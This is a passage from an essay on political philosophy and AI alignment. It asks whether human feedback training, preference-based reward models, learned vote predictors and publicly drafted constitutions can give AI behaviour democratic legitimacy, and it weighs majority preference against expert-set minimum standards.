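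Removing the reward model doesn't achieve this. Coyne observes that nearly all of his analysis of annotation still applies to DPO. The developer still chooses the annotators, their instructions and how to combine their answers, and DPO's implicit scores follow the same Borda rule. Switching to DPO also removes the reward model, which was the easiest component to test.

### Cases that nobody has judged

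Even with an unlimited labelling budget, people could judge only what a system writes during training. After release, the system answers new prompts, and nobody can vote on each answer before the user reads it. Training on human feedback therefore has to generalise from answers people have judged to answers they haven't, which leaves the question of when a sample of judgements can fairly represent the rest.

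*Representative Social Choice* gives a mathematical answer for yes-or-no issues. It treats a preference dataset as a random sample of pairs, each made up of one person and one issue. A policy's score in the whole population is the share of people who agree with its answer, averaged over all issues. Its score in the sample is the share of sampled judgements that it matches. For every available policy, the two scores are within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

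number of sampled judgements ≥ (c/ε²) · V · ( log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) )

Here c is a constant and V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the available policies are. It is the largest number of issues on which they can produce every possible combination of answers. V is 1 if every policy must be either strict about everything or lenient about everything, and at least 10 if policies can answer ten issues independently.

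Suppose ε is 0.05, and the policy that best fits the sample agrees with 70% of the sampled judgements. Its agreement with the whole population is then between 65% and 75%, and no other available policy can do more than 10 percentage points better. Halving ε takes slightly more than four times as many judgements. The formula doesn't include population size, so the same number of judgements can represent a city or a continent.

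This is the best theoretical defence of mediated input, because it gives conditions under which people who were never asked still get roughly what a full vote would have given them. But the conditions are hard to meet. Both the people and the issues must be sampled at random, whereas developers choose their annotators and prompts for convenience. The theory also samples important issues more often, so someone must decide how much each issue matters, which again gives them control over the agenda. Large language models are so flexible that V would be very large, so the formula could require far more judgements than any developer collects.

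The guarantee also covers only average agreement, so a policy that matches 70% of judgements might please a different 70% of people on each issue or the same 70% every time. The paper proves impossibility results like Arrow's for procedures based on samples when an issue has three or more possible answers.

The paper compares the risk of using a small sample to the risk that election candidates will tailor their message to a few flagship issues. Similarly, an AI policy can match people's views on the issues in the dataset but depart from them on all others. Direct feedback has the same weakness, because its effect on future outputs also depends on how the policy generalises.

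### A flawless predictor

Suppose a machine could predict every citizen's vote on every question without error, and the government stopped holding votes and enacted whatever the machine predicted. The outcomes would be the same as if people had voted. If something is still missing, then people want more from a vote than accuracy.

Revel and Pénigaud recall two writers who imagined something similar. In Isaac Asimov's *Franchise* (1955), a supercomputer called Multivac briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864) suspects that if someone found the formula for all our wants, we might stop wanting, because no one would want to "want according to a little table."

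Lazar and Manuali consider AI agents that vote on people's behalf, and at one point assume the agents work well. They concede that elected politicians often represent voters poorly, that such agents could be more faithful, and that the experiment is worth running. Such a system would also represent people who never get round to voting. But they think it would lose much of what makes democracy valuable.

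If a machine's predictions replaced voting, laws would no longer have citizens' authorisation. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still doesn't have the patient's consent. Likewise, correctly predicting that citizens would approve a law doesn't mean they have approved it. Citizens who vote can also change their minds at the last moment or refuse to take part. The machine would predict those decisions too, but its operators could ignore the predictions, and citizens would have given up their usual means of stopping the operators.

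People who lose a vote also need a reason to accept the result. In a majority vote, they can see that each person counted equally, and observers from both sides can watch the count. With the machine, they have to trust its operator. Occasional real votes on randomly chosen questions would partly solve this problem, since a flawless machine would match every one of them, but that means bringing back some voting.

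Lazar and Manuali put more weight on how people change one another's minds. Stand-ins usually work from people's initial stated preferences. To fix this, designers could consult people again or have the machine predict what they would think after a debate. Suppose it predicts that a debate would persuade a man to support a wealth tax, and the government introduces the tax without the debate. The law matches his predicted opinion, but he still opposes it and has never heard the arguments that would have changed his mind. Lazar and Manuali think that seeing an issue from an opponent's point of view is valuable whatever law results.

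The quality of the votes might also decline over time. People who no longer vote have less reason to follow politics, so the machine would predict the choices of less informed citizens. Lazar and Manuali point out that political conflict brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden, and that people active in public life come up with new proposals. A machine that predicts votes on existing proposals would not bring out that information or come up with new proposals.

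This argument is strong for voting but weak for per-instance feedback. A contractor who rates replies alone doesn't debate them with anyone, and the people who will use the system take no part. Replacing the contractor with a model that predicted their ratings perfectly would lose almost nothing that Lazar and Manuali value, because the rating process already lacked those things. For direct input to have democratic value, people would have to discuss the question and be able to see what became of their answers, so removing the reward model would not be enough.

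The loss also depends on the subject. Few people would miss a public debate about how long an assistant's replies should be, but people have more reason to want one about what it should refuse to do or how it should describe a political dispute. A predicted vote could still open a debate. Revel and Pénigaud would let a group use predictions of collective opinion to help find common ground, but they warn against making the results binding.

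### Public input on written rules

In a third arrangement, people decide general rules and a model applies them. This builds on constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model repeatedly revises its own answers to fit principles drawn from the list, and the developer trains on the revised answers. Next, given a prompt, two responses and some of the principles, a model judges which response fits the principles better. The developer trains a reward model on those judgements. The method therefore keeps the learned score, but people contribute principles to it rather than judgements of individual responses.

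Anthropic's researchers said they wrote the first constitution "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project with the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic instead consulted about 1,000 Americans, who submitted more than 1,000 proposals and cast some 38,000 votes on Polis. The researchers edited the most widely supported proposals into 75 principles and trained a model on them. They estimated that roughly half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, so consulting the public substantially changed the rules.

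OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge replies to contentious prompts, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the published document that sets out how its models should behave. The judgements mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI considered changes to the document and adopted some of them. People judged individual replies, as in ordinary RLHF, but their disagreements with the Model Spec led to revisions that anyone could read.

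| Arrangement | What people decide | What settles a case nobody judged | What an objector can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-instance feedback | Single outputs | The trained policy | The verdicts, if the developer publishes them |
| Reward model | A sample of comparisons | The reward model in training, then the policy | The comparisons and scores, if published, but no reasons |
| Public rules | General principles | A model that interprets the rules, then the policy | The rules, and whether outputs follow them |

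A readable rule is much easier to challenge than a learned score. Suppose a public constitution includes the principle "Be kind to people who are grieving". If the assistant replies curtly to someone whose dog has died, that person can point to the principle and say the assistant broke it. Someone else can argue that the principle is bad and propose another. If all they have is a score of 0.41 in favour of the curt reply, they can dispute the result but not the reasoning. They could work out what the reward model favours by testing many pairs of replies, but only if the developer gave them access.

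The language model that applies the rules still has to interpret them. A principle that favors kind replies doesn't settle whether two sentences of sympathy are kinder than a page. If a second principle favors short replies, the model also has to weigh one principle against the other. It therefore has a good deal of discretion, and its earlier training will influence how it uses it. A developer could reduce this discretion by publishing worked examples alongside the rules, much as courts publish their decisions.

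Turning public opinion into rules also takes editing. Lazar and Manuali discuss a project in which a language model drafted statements to represent participants' views, and 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. They suspect broad approval sometimes means a statement is vague enough to hide a disagreement. A rule that vague may give a model very little guidance. They also warn that language models that summarise public comments tend to miss rare but important ones, such as a few people's explanation of how a policy would harm them.

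Public rules come closer to Rousseau's scheme than direct feedback does, because people decide the general question and a steward applies the answer. He would still have rejected both projects, because he required the whole people to ratify a law, not a sample of 1,000. Both companies also remained free to ignore what they heard, so the projects were only consultations. Coyne makes a commitment to be bound a condition of annotators' authority. Readable rules at least let people see when a company departs from what the public asked for, provided that it publishes both the rules and the public's requests.

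### When the majority is wrong

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue against any attempt to align AI with what most people prefer, because majority approval doesn't make a norm right. They cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent punishment in a given month, and surveys in which majorities in many countries reject homosexuality. An assistant that faithfully represented such views where they are common would help perpetuate them.

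Their examples also show that a developer's choice of whose votes to count can determine the answer. About 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, so a global vote would probably go against it, while national votes in some countries would go in favour.

Kazeev and Phan propose minimum standards for AI systems that no vote can override. Under their proposal, a system should aim to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Beyond these standards, it should adapt to local conventions and to genuine differences in values, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation. They argue that the minimum standards differ from ordinary values because each is judged by something other than approval. For example, a claim is accurate if it matches reality, regardless of how many people believe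 it.

They consider the objection that democratically agreed norms have a legitimacy that a floor chosen by experts lacks. They reply that a legitimate process can produce bad norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. This is true, but a company doesn't gain the right to impose a rule just because the rule is good. Someone can think the majority is wrong about a question and still deny that a developer should settle it. Evidence that people decide badly therefore weakens the democratic argument but doesn't refute it, because the argument is about who may decide.

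Few democrats defend unlimited majority rule. Lazar and Manuali recommend majority voting with constitutional limits that protect basic rights and groups that would otherwise lose every vote. Such limits would cover several of Kazeev and Phan's examples better than their own floor does. For example, hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and an assistant could describe the practice accurately and honestly without condemning it. Ruling it out requires a judgement about children's rights, and that judgement has no external benchmark of the sort Kazeev and Phan rely on.

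Kazeev and Phan have a stronger reply based on how developers collect preferences now. In practice, they write, aligning a system with aggregate preferences means aligning it with whichever preferences the annotation budget happened to cover. Comparing a floor chosen by experts with the will of the people is therefore misleading, because no existing reward model expresses that will. Critics can at least dispute an explicit floor, and Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version with its reasons and let affected communities challenge it.

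Developers would still decide which questions belong to the floor and which the public may answer. Kazeev and Phan accept that people can reasonably disagree about where those boundaries lie. A developer that draws them alone controls the agenda for every later vote, so the public has as strong a claim to help draw them as to answer the questions above the floor.
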